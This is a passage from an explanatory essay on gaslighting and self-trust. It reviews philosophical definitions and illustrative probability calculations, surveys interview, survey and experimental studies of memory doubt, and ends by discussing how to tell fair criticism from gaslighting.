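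Gregory also has to seem credible to Paula. Telling someone that she doesn't see a situation properly implies that the speaker sees it at least somewhat better, and Spear thinks even an abrupt "that's crazy" implies this. If Paula seriously doubted Gregory's grasp of things, she would take his outbursts as a sign that something was wrong with *him*. He might still frighten her into obeying, but he could not make her think worse of her own mind.

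Spear compares Paula's situation to a disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are about equally informed and equally able to judge the matter. Suppose two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Conciliationists think each friend should become less sure of her answer, while defenders of the "steadfast" view think the disagreement alone doesn't require this. But the friends can check their answers with a calculator. When Gregory says that Paula's memory is failing, they disagree about one of the faculties she would use to settle the disagreement. Most people can ignore the circularity of relying on a faculty to assess that same faculty, but Gregory has given Paula a reason to worry about it.

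Paula's willingness to listen to Gregory isn't foolish either. If a close friend told you that you had been misremembering things lately and might have early Alzheimer's disease, you would be wise to take the warning seriously. Spear points out that gaslighting often mimics such cases. Gregory may say much the same things as the friend, with the same air of concern, but he put the watch in Paula's bag himself, and she cannot see that. She has to give up either her self-trust or her view of him as a sincere and competent judge. Spear doesn't think she must give in, but that leaves open when it would be reasonable to do so.

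Spear treats self-trust as a belief, roughly that one's faculties are working and that the conclusions one draws from them are mostly right. If Jones is correct that self-trust can differ from one's beliefs, Gregory could make Paula distrust herself without changing her beliefs, and learning the truth might not restore her self-trust. In the film, she recovers at once and taunts Gregory while he is tied to a chair, which on Jones's view is one of the less realistic parts of the story.

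### A calculation

Suppose that before any dispute Paula gives a probability of 95% to her memory being sound and, independently, 90% to Gregory being honest and accurate. She then mentions the letter, and he flatly denies that it existed. If her memory were sound and he were honest and accurate, he would not have contradicted her, so she can rule out that combination. Three others remain:

- Her memory is sound, and he is dishonest or mistaken: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095.
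- Her memory is unsound, and he is honest and accurate: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.
- Her memory is unsound, and he is dishonest or mistaken: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

These add up to 0.145. If his denial is equally likely in all three cases, she should now give her memory a probability of 0.095 / 0.145, or about 66%. Her confidence in Gregory should fall even further, to 0.045 / 0.145, or about 31%. The result changes greatly with how far she trusted each of them beforehand:

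| Trust in her memory before | Trust in him before | Trust in her memory after | Trust in him after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 31% |
| 95% | 99% | 16% | 83% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 90% | 29% | 64% |

If Paula had trusted Gregory at 99%, his denial would have reduced her confidence in her memory to about 16%, although her memory was as good as before. She would then have doubted herself five times as much as she doubted him, so she would mostly have blamed herself. If she had trusted him no more than a coin toss, she would have lost very little confidence, as Spear would expect. People who already trust themselves less than they should, as Clara did, are also much easier to shake. If Paula had started with 80% confidence in her memory, she would have fallen to 29% with the same trust in Gregory as in the original example.

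The assumption that his denial is equally likely in all three cases may overstate how much confidence Paula keeps in her memory. She might think that even a dishonest or mistaken man would seldom deny something so obvious. If she thinks such a man is only half as likely to deny it as an honest and accurate man who has caught a real error, her confidence in her memory falls from 95% to 50%. An outrageous lie can do more harm than a cautious one because its target finds it hard to imagine anyone telling it.

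On these assumptions, a second flat denial would change nothing, since the first has already ruled out everything a denial could. To lower her confidence further, Gregory needs something new, like the watch. Suppose she is 66% confident that her memory is sound, and thinks she is five times as likely to find his watch in her bag if it is unsound as if it is sound. Finding the watch there would lower her confidence to about 28%. Gregory also has good reason to keep her away from people she could ask. If someone else in the house remembered hearing her read the letter, and she thought such support five times as likely if her memory was sound as if it was unsound, her confidence would rise from 66% to about 90%.

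This calculation assumes that Paula is a very orderly reasoner, and experiments are needed to find out how real people respond to contradiction. It also leaves out threats. Pat's fear of losing Collier would not appear in it, though that fear might change the probabilities Pat started with.

### Dodging the evidence and blaming the target

Someone who knows that the evidence is against him may avoid discussing it. Stark (2019), in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, imagines a man, Norm, who is always late to meet his friend Robin. When she says that this is disrespectful, he denies it and tells her she is too sensitive. After they have had the same argument many times, he tells her that she really has a problem with time, and she starts to wonder whether she is too inflexible.

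According to Stark, Norm uses two tactics. The first is sidestepping the evidence. He rushes to defend himself and refuses to consider whether Robin has a point, when he could explain why he was late or go through the dates with her. Other people sidestep by ridiculing the complaint, changing the subject or calling the complainer a hypocrite. The second tactic, which Stark calls displacement, is attributing Robin's complaint to some defect in her. They end up discussing her temperament instead of his lateness.

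The defect a gaslighter points to may be real. Suppose Robin is so intolerant of lateness that it counts as a character flaw, and Norm knows this. He is still gaslighting her if he uses that flaw to excuse behaviour that anyone could fairly complain about.

Stark adds that the target's judgment must be justifiable and the gaslighter's unjustified. If Robin complains that Norm disrespects her by wearing loafers, he can tell her she is wrong without gaslighting her. He also isn't gaslighting her if he denies being late when a fault in her calendar app made her expect him too early. If the fault is in his calendar instead, he really is late, but Stark still doesn't count his denial as gaslighting because he has evidence that he is on time.

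She still does not count it as gaslighting if Norm, relying on his faulty calendar, goes on to say that Robin is neurotic and full of pent-up anger at men. She calls this objectionable, but argues that he also gave Robin a reason he had grounds to think was good. The distinction makes sense for judging Norm's honesty, but it is less helpful for explaining what happens to Robin. Being told that she is neurotic could hurt her self-trust as much when his calendar is wrong as when he is making excuses.

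Stark and Spear also differ slightly over what gives a gaslighter influence over his target. Stark says that the target must care what he believes, for example because she wants his approval. Robin could want Norm's approval without thinking him a good judge of punctuality. On Spear's view, she would also have to find him credible before he could change her assessment of herself. Caring and finding credible probably often go together, since people tend to care what their friends think and also to believe them.

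Stark's main concern is the widespread denial of women's testimony about what men have done to them. She argues that as the evidence for a woman's testimony gets stronger, the defects attributed to her become more sinister. Norm can blame Robin's memory as long as nobody has kept a record. But Daniel Holtzclaw, a police officer convicted of sexually assaulting black women, faced physical evidence that Stark calls incontrovertible, and he claimed his accusers were lying for money.

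But a woman who is telling the truth knows she isn't lying, so this accusation is unlikely to make her doubt her memory. It is more likely to keep her, or other women, from speaking. Stark's definition covers such cases because it includes making a target *suppress* her judgment as well as doubt it. If gaslighting requires self-doubt, these cases are better described as intimidation.

### The target's dilemma

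Kirk-Giannini's definition centres on the dilemma the target faces. In Hamilton's play, Jack tells his wife, Bella, that she cannot trust what she sees the lamps do. She has to conclude either that something is seriously wrong with how she forms basic beliefs or that Jack cannot be trusted, which would probably end the marriage. Spear had described much the same choice, but Kirk-Giannini thinks that presenting someone with it can be gaslighting whatever the speaker intends, which other philosophers dispute.

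His definition of 2023 says that one person gaslights another about a particular claim when four conditions hold:

1. He intentionally communicates the claim to her.
2. She knows, and he could know, that if the claim is true, she has good reason to think she lacks basic competence in some domain.
3. He does not know that the claim is true, and does not know that she lacks the competence.
4. She gives significant weight to what he says.

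The third condition excludes the friend who correctly warns you about your memory, if the friend has good enough grounds. The fourth excludes the stranger on the train. The word "basic" in the second was meant to exclude ordinary professional disputes. If one palaeontologist tells another that her view of why the dinosaurs died out is implausible, she too must either accept his opinion or think less of it, but nobody would call this gaslighting. Kirk-Giannini explained that such views depend on advanced skills, not basic ones such as seeing and remembering.

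Hill (2024) argues against this restriction in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*). He starts from a real report, also used by Abramson, of a graduate student who left a field of philosophy because of many small incidents. When she told fellow students that people ignored her because of her gender, they asked for examples, then went through them one by one to show that she had misinterpreted them or overreacted.

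Hill first imagines that she judges the examples by experience while her peers rely on statistics, and that each side takes the other seriously. Kirk-Giannini's definition then seems to allow that she might be gaslighting *them*, since if she is right, they are bad at recognising discrimination. Kirk-Giannini could reply that she questions only their advanced statistical reasoning, which isn't a basic competence. But in Hill's next version, her peers know that she is right and tell her that women, though they have every basic competence, are incapable of the advanced statistics needed to understand her examples. She begins to think that they may be right about her. The original definition doesn't count this as gaslighting, although it looks like a textbook case.

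In *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, Kirk-Giannini (2025) concedes the point and drops the word "basic". To exclude the palaeontologists, he now considers how strongly a claim challenges someone's competence. The challenge is strong if the claim's truth would be good evidence that she lacks that competence. Telling a palaeontologist that her theory is implausible is not a strong challenge, because even an excellent palaeontologist can hold a mistaken theory after missing a subtle flaw in a research paper. But telling a woman that no woman can do advanced statistics is as strong a challenge as possible, because if the claim were true, she could not do advanced statistics.

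This also explains why typical gaslighters attack perception and memory. If you see a large yellow vase in good light, you cannot easily mistake its colour unless something is wrong with your eyes, so a friend who insists even once that it is blue is challenging your eyesight. Some everyday judgments are less secure. Suppose a colleague smirks during a talk. You think he has an objection to the speaker, and I think he has stolen a bottle of wine from the reception. My guess doesn't cast doubt on your ability to read faces, because the smirk was hard to read.

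Hill seems right about his example, and the revised definition has the further advantage of covering attacks on trained skills, as when a colleague keeps telling an engineer that she can't diagnose a pump. But it leaves open how strong a challenge has to be, as does Kirk-Giannini. Gaslighters often use weak challenges. A lost brooch or a watch in the wrong bag is poor evidence of a failing memory, but several such incidents together are fairly good evidence. Kirk-Giannini could apply his test to Gregory's repeated general claim that Paula's memory isn't working. It is harder to see how he would treat a gaslighter who let the incidents accumulate without ever making that claim outright.

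The four accounts also disagree about whether the physician in Benson's example, who sincerely misdiagnoses his wife, is gaslighting her. Kirk-Giannini would say that he is. Stark would excuse him if the medicine of his day justified the diagnosis. For Abramson and Spear, the answer would depend on whether he was trying, perhaps without realising it, to stop his wife from disagreeing with him. She could lose her self-trust whichever account is right.

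### Lying, silencing and ordinary disagreement

Abramson thinks people now use the word "gaslighting" too loosely. According to the Publishers Weekly review of her book *On Gaslighting*, she complains that they apply it to dismissal, shaming and betrayal. Even without choosing among the four accounts, one can distinguish gaslighting from several things that resemble it.

A lie usually gives someone a false belief about the world without changing her opinion of her own abilities. If Ruth's brother falsely tells her that he has paid the landlord, she is wrong about the rent, but she doesn't trust her memory any less. When Gregory says he is going out on business, he is only lying, but when he tells Paula that she imagined the footsteps, he is gaslighting her. On Kirk-Giannini's account, someone can also gaslight without lying, because he may believe what he says.

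Silencing stops a person from speaking or keeps others from listening, but she may remain quite sure that she is right. Spear distinguishes gaslighting from turning everyone else against a person and from leaving her no choice but to comply. He notes that killing a critic would also end her criticism, but a gaslighter wants her to change her attitude to herself. Gaslighting and silencing can still occur together. In a passage that the London Review of Books quotes, Abramson says that a gaslighter wants others to dismiss his target's protests as paranoid or oversensitive rants, and wants her to see herself that way too.

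Disagreement is the hardest to tell apart from gaslighting, because even an honest contradiction from someone we trust should usually make us less sure of ourselves. So far, Ruth's brother has only denied that they talked about the rent. He may have forgotten the conversation, or he may be right. He might instead admit that they talked, but say that he offered to help if he could and that she took this for a promise. In *Communicative Gaslighting*, McDonald (2024) discusses how people can be brought to doubt their understanding of what someone said to them, and Ruth could well begin to doubt hers. But people misunderstand each other, so neither reply is a strong challenge to her competence.

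It would be different if he refused to look at Ruth's diary, told her that she has always imagined things, and secretly deleted the message in which he had agreed to pay. Stark would say he was dodging the evidence and blaming a defect in Ruth, and Kirk-Giannini would say he was strongly challenging her memory. If he were simply disagreeing with her, he would have no reason to object to her diary or to her asking their sister.

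## What psychological studies of gaslighting and memory doubt have found

Philosophers built their accounts of gaslighting mostly on films, invented cases and a few real reports. Such cases can explain how someone might lose her self-trust, but not how often this happens or whether it happens as philosophers suppose. Psychologists and sociologists have only recently begun to study gaslighting. Adair (2025), in *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed nearly a hundred publications that had appeared by September 2024, about 90% of them in the last ten years. Only 63 reported empirical research, of which 47 were qualitative, ten used mixed methods and six were quantitative. Adair examined how researchers define gaslighting and did not assess the quality of their work. Adair's count of 41 publications that describe the manipulation of memory therefore reflects what researchers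 write about, not how often gaslighters do it.

### Interviews with abused women

For *The Sociology of Gaslighting*, Sweet (2019) interviewed 43 women from domestic violence support groups in and around Chicago. Most interviews lasted two to four hours, and she spoke to twelve of the women more than once. She began with open questions about their lives. Later she told each woman that other women's partners had called them "crazy" or made them feel that way, and asked whether hers had done the same. Forty said their abusers had called them crazy, and all 43 described some degree of gaslighting.

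Some of the men behaved much like Gregory. Ebony's partner stole her money and told her she had carelessly lost it. Emily's husband took her keys so that she couldn't leave the house, then insisted she had lost them "again". Jenn's boyfriend lied about what colour shirt he had worn the day before. Several women said they preferred physical violence to this treatment and sometimes provoked it. One of them, Maria S., thought being hit would confirm that the abuse was real.

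Sweet argues that gaslighting does serious damage when the abuser can draw on social inequalities. Susan, a poor black woman, had called the police so often that they treated her as the problem. While she told them about one assault, her boyfriend asked her in a tone of concern whether she was blanking out. Delma lived in the United States without legal status, and her husband invented stories about immigration officers looking for her in the neighbourhood, so she shut herself in the house. Fabiola had emigrated to be with her boyfriend, who reminded her that she had nobody else there. These women had fewer people to ask for a second opinion, and good reason to fear asking the authorities.

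The interviews are good evidence of how unequal power can help a gaslighter, but weaker evidence of how much difference it makes. Every woman in the sample had experienced gaslighting, which Sweet acknowledges limits her ability to explain gaslighting by comparing the women. She also claims that women typically lack the cultural, economic and political resources to gaslight men, but she could not test this because she interviewed only women.

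Not all 43 women lost their self-trust. Sweet defines gaslighting as a set of attempts to make someone seem or feel crazy, and these attempts can fail. Rosa's husband kept accusing her of affairs he had invented, and she told him that *he* was the crazy one, though she admitted that she sometimes felt confused. But Rosalyn began to believe her former partner's story that she had lost her mind and was desperate to get him back. The 43 life stories differ in too many other ways to establish why the two women responded so differently.

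### What targets report about the effects

Klein, Li and Wood (2023), in *A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships*, asked 65 people who said a romantic partner had gaslit them to describe in writing what had happened. Participants were 18 to 69 years old, with an average age of 29, and 48 were women. According to McGill University, Klein and his colleagues identified two main motives in the answers. Some gaslighters wanted to avoid accountability for something, such as an affair, and others wanted to control what their partners did. Norm, who blamed Robin for minding his lateness, had the first motive, and Gregory had both to some degree. But these motives were reported by the targets, who could only infer what their partners wanted.

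The targets reported a diminished sense of self, became more guarded, and trusted other people less. Discovering that her partner deceived her gives a person reason to doubt both other people and her ability to choose whom to trust, so she may not rely more on others' judgment even when she doubts her own. The survivors of incest and rape whom Brothers described had similar doubts.

Klein and his colleagues also describe how gaslighting ends. In their diagram, reproduced by Medical Xpress (2023), the cycle continues until the target gains insight into the abuse, which begins her recovery. That is plausible, but their recruitment method almost guaranteed this finding, because anyone who volunteers for a study of gaslighting already believes that it happened to her. Someone who still blamed her own memory rather than suspecting abuse would not have answered the advertisement.

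Other volunteers may have experienced something milder. In experiments for her doctoral thesis, *Gaslighting: Covert Control in Intimate Partner Violence*, Darke (2025) found that the public has a vague understanding of the term "gaslighting". Some people who say a partner gaslit them may therefore mean only that he lied or disagreed with them, a usage Abramson complains about.

*Understanding Gaslighting*, a preprint, is the survey most directly relevant to self-trust. It gave 250 young adults questionnaires and open-ended questions about gaslighting, and analysed the answers with language-processing software. Romantic partners were the most common gaslighters. People who reported more severe, frequent and long-lasting gaslighting also reported more trouble with their memories, including memories unrelated to the gaslighting. This fits Spear's view that gaslighters aim to cause a general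 loss of self-trust.

However, these reports of memory problems show what people thought of their memories, not how accurate those memories were. That is the right thing to measure in a study of self-trust, but it doesn't establish what caused the distrust. Gaslighting may have made people distrust their memories, or people who already distrusted them may have been easier to gaslight. Depression may also have led some participants to take a gloomy view of both their memories and their former partners. Participants also reported a few welcome effects, such as becoming better at noticing manipulative people.

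### Measuring exposure to gaslighting

In 2014, the U.S. National Domestic Violence Hotline surveyed about 2,500 women who had called it. Sweet reports that 73.8% thought a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were going crazy. Just over half said a partner had threatened to tell the authorities they were crazy, to keep them from something they wanted or needed.

The newsletter post *The Questionnaire That Finally Put Gaslighting Under a Microscope*, by toxictypes, describes a scale by the researchers Dapperger and Renner. It reports that about two thirds of 735 German adults had experienced gaslighting at some point in their lives. For nearly half of those, it had lasted several years. The overall rate is almost as high as the one among women who called a hotline for help, probably because the German questionnaire also picked up milder behaviour, so the two percentages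 cannot sensibly be compared.

Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how much gaslighting a person has experienced. In *The gaslighting relationship exposure inventory*, Tager-Shafrir, Szepsenwol and colleagues developed an eleven-item scale and tested it on 509 Israelis and 395 Americans in romantic relationships. Tager-Shafrir told PsyPost that the team particularly wanted to compare the impact of gaslighting with other kinds of abuse. This comparison matters because a man who gaslights his wife may also insult her and control her money. If she is depressed, any of these could be the reason.

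Psychologists have found that people who report more gaslighting tend to report more depression and anxiety, and lower self-esteem. Even if researchers could account for every other kind of abuse, they could not tell from answers collected at one time whether the gaslighting or these problems came first. A depressed person, for example, might remember an ordinary quarrel as an attack on their sanity.

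Questionnaires have another weakness that is specific to gaslighting. To report it, a person has to trust her own view of what her partner is doing. If Paula had filled out a questionnaire when she was at her worst, she might have answered that her husband was kind about her terrible memory. The most successful gaslighting could therefore produce some of the lowest scores. Repeating the questionnaire after the relationship ended would show whether people's answers change, but not which answers were right.

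Depression and self-esteem are also poor substitutes for intellectual self-trust, since a miserable person can be quite sure of what she saw. *They're out to take away your sanity* comes closer to studying self-trust, using interviews with survivors of partner violence to examine what gaslighting does to a person's sense of herself as a knower.

### Learning to expect one's own errors

Klein, Wood and Bartz (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting*, propose an explanation of how gaslighting works. They think earlier explanations relied on unfalsifiable psychodynamic theories. Their own starts from prediction error minimisation, which Discover's *Gaslighters Take Over the Learning Process, Making Their Targets Question Themselves* explains as learning from surprise. When something unexpected happens, a person adjusts her expectations so that they fit better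 next time.

A gaslighter surprises his partner and then explains the surprise to her. For example, he denies a conversation that she clearly remembers. When she wonders why, he tells her that she is irrational or cannot tell what is real. If she accepts this, she changes her beliefs about herself as well as about the conversation. After enough such episodes, she expects to be wrong before he says anything.

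Klein, Wood and Bartz combine this with several older theories. Attachment theorists hold that people depend on those closest to them for security, and shared reality theorists hold that people want to see the world as those close to them see it. Symbolic interactionists think people form their picture of themselves from how others treat them, and relational theorists of self-trust hold a similar view.

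A simple calculation, not from their paper, shows how such learning could work. Suppose Ruth expects 5% of her clear memories to be wrong. Each time someone contradicts her and blames her memory, she moves that expectation a fixed fraction of the way towards 100%. The fraction is 10% if she trusts the person and 1% if she hardly trusts him.

| Contradictions so far | Errors she expects, if she trusts him | Errors she expects, if she hardly trusts him |
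|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 44% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 14% |
| 20 | 88% | 22% |

On these assumptions, ten contradictions from someone Ruth trusts do much more harm than twenty from someone she doesn't. Repetition also matters here, unlike in the earlier calculation about Paula, because Ruth learns in small steps, as people learn habits.

Isolation matters too. Suppose Ruth moves her expected error rate 10% of the way back towards zero whenever somebody confirms one of her memories. In the long run, that rate will hover around the proportion of episodes in which someone contradicts her, whatever it was at first. If she gets nine confirmations for every contradiction, it will settle at about 10%. If she then loses touch with the friends who provided eight of those nine, it will rise to about 50%, even though nobody contradicts her more often than before. This would help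 explain why, as Klein writes in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, friends and family seem to be key to helping people escape and recover.

Klein told McGill University that on this model gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person, although he thinks future research might find that people with a history of trauma or certain attachment styles are more susceptible. Sweet, by contrast, thinks inequality makes gaslighting effective, but the two views are compatible if trust makes a target willing to learn the wrong lesson and a lack of power makes it harder for her to leave or to find anyone who will correct it. The model is still a proposal, and Klein hopes later research will validate its components.

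### Experiments in which someone challenges a true memory

Experimenters can control who contradicts whom, so they can test what effect the contradiction has. Psychologists were already doing this with witnesses. If two people see a crime and then discuss it, one may tell the police that the criminal's grey coat was brown because the other remembered it as brown. Psychologists call this memory conformity. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories* describes an early experiment in which pairs of people studied a list of words and then took turns answering questions about it. The person who answered second was strongly influenced by the first person's answer, and in one version the first person was working for the experimenter.

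In 2025, Lillian Darke, Helen Paterson and Celine van Golde adapted this method to couples. QOSHE's *How Gaslighters Con Their Partners into Believing Them* (2026) describes the study's four sessions. The partners first chose some shared memories, such as a dinner together, without telling each other the details. The experimenter then randomly picked one partner to mislead the other by reading out false details and insisting they were correct. Afterwards, both partners filled in a memory questionnaire again. Slightly more than a quarter of the misled partners changed their accounts to match the false details. The rest still expressed uncertainty about what they remembered.

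A single challenge from a partner can change what some people say they remember, though most participants kept to their own version. Those who changed their answers may not have changed their minds. Darke and her colleagues point out that disagreeing with a partner has social downsides, and some participants may have given way to avoid a quarrel. The experiment cannot separate the pressure that Abramson emphasises from the trust that Spear emphasises, because both would make participants more likely to change their answers.

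Participants may also have had good reason to change their answers, because most people remember the details of a dinner imperfectly, and a partner who was there and is usually honest is a good source. The experiment therefore shows that people rely on their partners' memories, as they should, and that a dishonest partner can exploit this. To find out how much prior trust contributes, researchers would also need to have strangers challenge some participants in the same way. If Spear is right, the strangers should do less damage.

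Some psychologists distinguish remembering an event from believing it happened. A person has a nonbelieved memory if she still has vivid images of an event but no longer believes it occurred. According to In-Mind's *Can you nonbelieve it*, psychologists once thought such memories were extraordinarily rare. In 2012, Andrew Clark and his colleagues produced them with doctored video clips that appeared to show participants performing actions they had not performed. When the researchers later revealed that the clips were fake, participants' belief weakened for 14% to 26% of the fake actions, but their vivid recollections remained. The following year, Henry Otgaar, Alan Scoboria and Tom Smeets obtained nonbelieved memories in children and adults after implanting false memories in them.

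These participants were right to stop believing, because the events had not happened. A target of gaslighting is pushed to doubt events that did happen. In 2014, Giuliana Mazzoni, Clark and Robert Nash challenged people's memories of true experiences. The title of their paper, as listed by In-Mind, reports that denying such experiences undermines belief in them but not judgments of remembering. Experimenters have had similar success with word lists by telling people they were wrong about words they had recognised correctly.

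If this happens in ordinary life, Ruth could still picture her brother at the kitchen table agreeing to pay half the rent, but no longer believe that he did. She would be like Jones's phobic woman, to whom a dog still looks dangerous even though she believes it is harmless. A gaslighter may therefore leave his target's memories largely intact and damage only her willingness to rely on them.

### Whether doubt spreads, and how one could find out

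A person can give up one memory without losing trust in their memory as a whole. Ruth might accept that she was wrong about the rent and still be as sure as ever of her memory of what her clients tell her. Darke writes in her thesis that a partner's challenges to shared memories can affect confidence, wellbeing and self-perception as well as recall, which suggests that doubt can spread beyond the disputed memory. But the couples experiment used a one-off challenge, so it could not show whether repeated challenges gradually reduce people's confidence, as the learning model predicts.

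Surveys and interviews reach people whose partners gaslit them for years, but they rely on those people's memory and judgment, which gaslighting is supposed to damage. Experiments avoid this problem, but they challenge people's memories only briefly and mildly, and it would be unethical to spend months trying to convince participants that they were losing their minds. The two kinds of evidence agree, which is encouraging, but the agreement could be misleading if people recover from a single challenge within days and fail to recover from repeated challenges only when they are also frightened or isolated.

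Researchers could narrow the gap by following couples for a year or two. They could measure each partner's confidence in their own memory and its accuracy at the start and again later, and have both partners keep diaries of their disagreements. If confidence fell after contradictions while accuracy stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of cause than a one-time questionnaire. A short experiment could also test the effect of isolation by letting half of the misled participants consult a friend who had been at the same dinner. Unequal power is harder to study because an experimenter cannot assign someone to be poor or to fear deportation. But she could have either a manager or a colleague of equal rank contradict an employee about the same meeting, and compare whose denial leaves the employee with more lasting doubt.

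## When to keep trusting oneself and how self-trust is rebuilt

Experiments can show whether contradicting people lowers their confidence in their memories, but not whether it should. If Ruth's brother told her that her memory was failing, she might be wise to see a doctor, or she might be giving up self-trust she ought to keep. Spear proposes a rule for such cases, based on what kind of reason she has for doubting herself.

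### Evidence and other reasons for self-doubt

An epistemic reason for a belief makes the belief more likely to be true, whereas a prudential reason makes it good for someone to hold it. If being sure she will recover makes a patient's illness easier to bear, she has a prudential reason to be sure, whatever her odds. The Victorian mathematician William Clifford thought that nobody should ever believe anything on insufficient evidence, but the philosopher William James made exceptions for some momentous questions, such as religious ones. Spear grants James's exceptions for the sake of argument, but does not extend them to self-trust. He thinks only epistemic reasons should lead a person to accept that her judgment is generally unsound. On his view, Pat should not decide that she is unfit to manage her own life just to keep Collier from leaving her.

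Spear argues that prudential reasons are no use to someone who has lost all self-trust. If Pat thinks her judgment is generally unsound, she can't rely on her judgment that marrying Collier would be good for her. She would then no longer have grounds to want the marriage for which she stopped trusting herself.

One might object that people sometimes have good prudential reasons to stop judging for themselves, as a patient does when she agrees to a general anaesthetic. Being unconscious an hour later doesn't make her decision any less sound. But she doesn't have to believe that her judgment was already unsound when she agreed, and Pat would. Someone with excellent evidence that her mind is failing faces a similar puzzle, since she has to use her mind to assess the evidence. Spear acknowledges this puzzle but doesn't solve it. His rule still seems right, because whether Collier leaves has no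 bearing on how well Pat judges.

The rule covers only global self-trust. Spear sees nothing wrong with relying on someone who has better eyesight or is better at mathematics. He even allows that a person might harmlessly accept someone else's account of last night's party because arguing about it would be painful, though he is inclined to think it a mistake if she really changes her mind instead of just dropping the subject. That reservation matters because small concessions can add up to general self-doubt. If Ruth came to believe her brother's version of every family disagreement to keep the peace, she might later mistake all the times she was "wrong" for evidence that her memory is unreliable.

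Sometimes a person has good enough evidence to doubt herself. Suppose qualified doctors diagnose early Alzheimer's disease, and relatives whom the patient trusts remind her of particular recent incidents that fit the diagnosis. Spear thinks it would be arrogant of her to ignore this evidence. But she should doubt only the abilities that the evidence calls into question. A woman who forgets recent conversations may still be a good judge, for example, of whether her nephew is after her money.

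### When a gaslighter fabricates the evidence

Spear concludes that a target should usually treat gaslighting behaviour as a reason to trust the gaslighter less. He makes an exception for a gaslighter so skilled at fabricating evidence that the target, given what she knows, should conclude that her mind is failing. The rule therefore helps a target resist threats but doesn't protect her from convincing fabricated evidence. In the earlier calculation, if Paula trusted Gregory almost completely, she had good reason to doubt her memory after a single denial.

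Spear draws on Robert Pasnau, who argued in 2015 that self-trust and rationality are both valuable in themselves and can conflict. If only rationality mattered, Pasnau thinks, each of the friends who got different answers when dividing a restaurant bill should move towards the other's answer. But one of them may recheck the bill and find that it still looks the same to her. If she moved, her belief would no longer fit the evidence as she sees it. Self-trust requires some fit of this kind, so she may give her own answer extra weight. Spear suggests that a target of gaslighting may likewise go on trusting herself despite some evidence that she shouldn't.

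Neither philosopher claims that she may ignore unlimited evidence, but it is hard to say how much would be too much. The combined view is also lopsided, because Pat may not give up her self-trust to save her relationship but may keep it partly because it is valuable, which is no evidence that she judges well. One could reply that someone who wrongly keeps her self-trust can still investigate and discover her mistake, while someone who wrongly gives it up loses the means of finding out. This is a good defence of Paula, but it is less convincing for a man with early Alzheimer's who insists on driving, since he may hurt somebody before he discovers his mistake. The engineer who wouldn't check his pump could also appeal to Pasnau, because the pump still looked fine to him.

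### Are targets responsible for giving way?

If targets ought to keep trusting themselves, then those who give way seem to be at fault. Spear accepts this for some of them. He thinks a target is partly responsible for giving way if she meets two conditions:

- She has enough reasons, concerning herself, the gaslighter and their situation, to make it reasonable to go on trusting herself.
- She is psychologically able, at least in principle, to recognise those reasons and respond to them.

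Paula probably doesn't meet the first condition, because Gregory controls most of what she knows. Pat has plenty of evidence that Collier is selfish, so her responsibility depends on whether her dread of losing him keeps her from seeing it. Spear thinks that many targets probably cannot resist, and that social conditions prevent some people from ever developing the self-trust they are entitled to. He adds that a target's responsibility never reduces the gaslighter's.

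The words "at least in principle" make the second condition too easy to meet. Almost anyone who had a quiet month to think and a candid friend could see through a dishonest partner, but few targets have either. It would be fairer to ask what a target could do in her actual circumstances. A woman who has learned to blame herself for every lost key may also hear this view as one more accusation. Still, saying that targets are never responsible treats their reasoning as if it made no difference, and a target may want to know what she could do differently next time.

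### Mistaking criticism for gaslighting

People can also become too quick to suspect gaslighting. Munch-Jurisic argues in *Are you gaslighting me?* that repeated gaslighting can leave people with a habit of expecting it whenever anyone questions what they say. The habit is partly physical. Just as the thought of biting into a lemon can make a person's mouth water, the thought of entering a certain building can make their heart race. Munch-Jurisic blames the places where people acquire this habit rather than the people, because it protects them there.

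The habit of expecting gaslighting can help a person in one place and harm her in another. Suppose eight out of ten challenges a woman faces in her department are attempts to belittle her. If she expects gaslighting every time, she will be right eight times out of ten. If she then moves to a department where only one challenge in ten is of this kind and keeps the habit, she will be wrong nine times out of ten, and each time she will dismiss a criticism she could have used.

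One of Abramson's examples of gaslighting may not be gaslighting. As a student in Paris, Simone de Beauvoir explained a moral theory of hers to Jean-Paul Sartre in the Luxembourg Gardens. They argued for three hours until she admitted defeat, no longer sure what she thought or whether she thought at all. Miranda Fricker treats the episode as testimonial injustice. Munch-Jurisic objects that Beauvoir herself saw it differently. Beauvoir wrote that many of her opinions had turned out to rest on prejudice or thoughtlessness, and that her future now looked harder but also more real. If she had dismissed Sartre's objections as gaslighting, she would not have learned this from them.

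Beauvoir's account deserves weight, but it can't settle whether Sartre was gaslighting her, because a target who has come to agree with her gaslighter would also say that he was right. Munch-Jurisic concedes that Beauvoir might have profited from the conversation even if he was. Sartre's conduct during those three hours is better evidence, and as far as one can tell from her description, he attacked her theory rather than her sanity.

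Munch-Jurisic also discusses a scene from Elena Ferrante's Neapolitan novels. Elena, a porter's daughter from Naples, sits an entrance examination in Pisa. One professor tells her that she doesn't argue logically, and another asks her increasingly exacting questions until she gives up. She cries afterwards and decides that she was never really clever. Then she learns that she has passed. Munch-Jurisic grants that the examiners may well have been snobbish and sexist, but they were also finding out what Elena knew. Most people never get such a clear answer, and someone left with a suspicion may avoid the next examination or meeting, including those where she would have found support.

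Spear's description of a well-supported diagnosis and Stark's account of how gaslighters dodge evidence suggest some ways to tell fair criticism from gaslighting:

| | Fair criticism | Gaslighting | When this can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The critic points to particular mistakes and discusses them | The gaslighter changes the subject or blames a defect in the target | The evidence may be fabricated, like the watch in Paula's handbag |
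| Outside checks | The critic is happy for her to consult records and other people | The gaslighter discourages this | He may already have misled the people she would ask |
| Scope | The criticism concerns one memory, argument or skill | The criticism concerns her mind in general | A diagnosis of dementia is broad and may be correct |

Openness to outside checks is probably the most useful of these signs because it is the hardest to fake. Gregory could easily hide a watch, but he couldn't safely let Paula discuss the lamps with a detective. Rudeness is a much less useful sign, since honest critics are often rude and Gregory was usually polite. Ruth could therefore start by asking her brother to go through her diary with her.

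### Groups that rebuild self-trust

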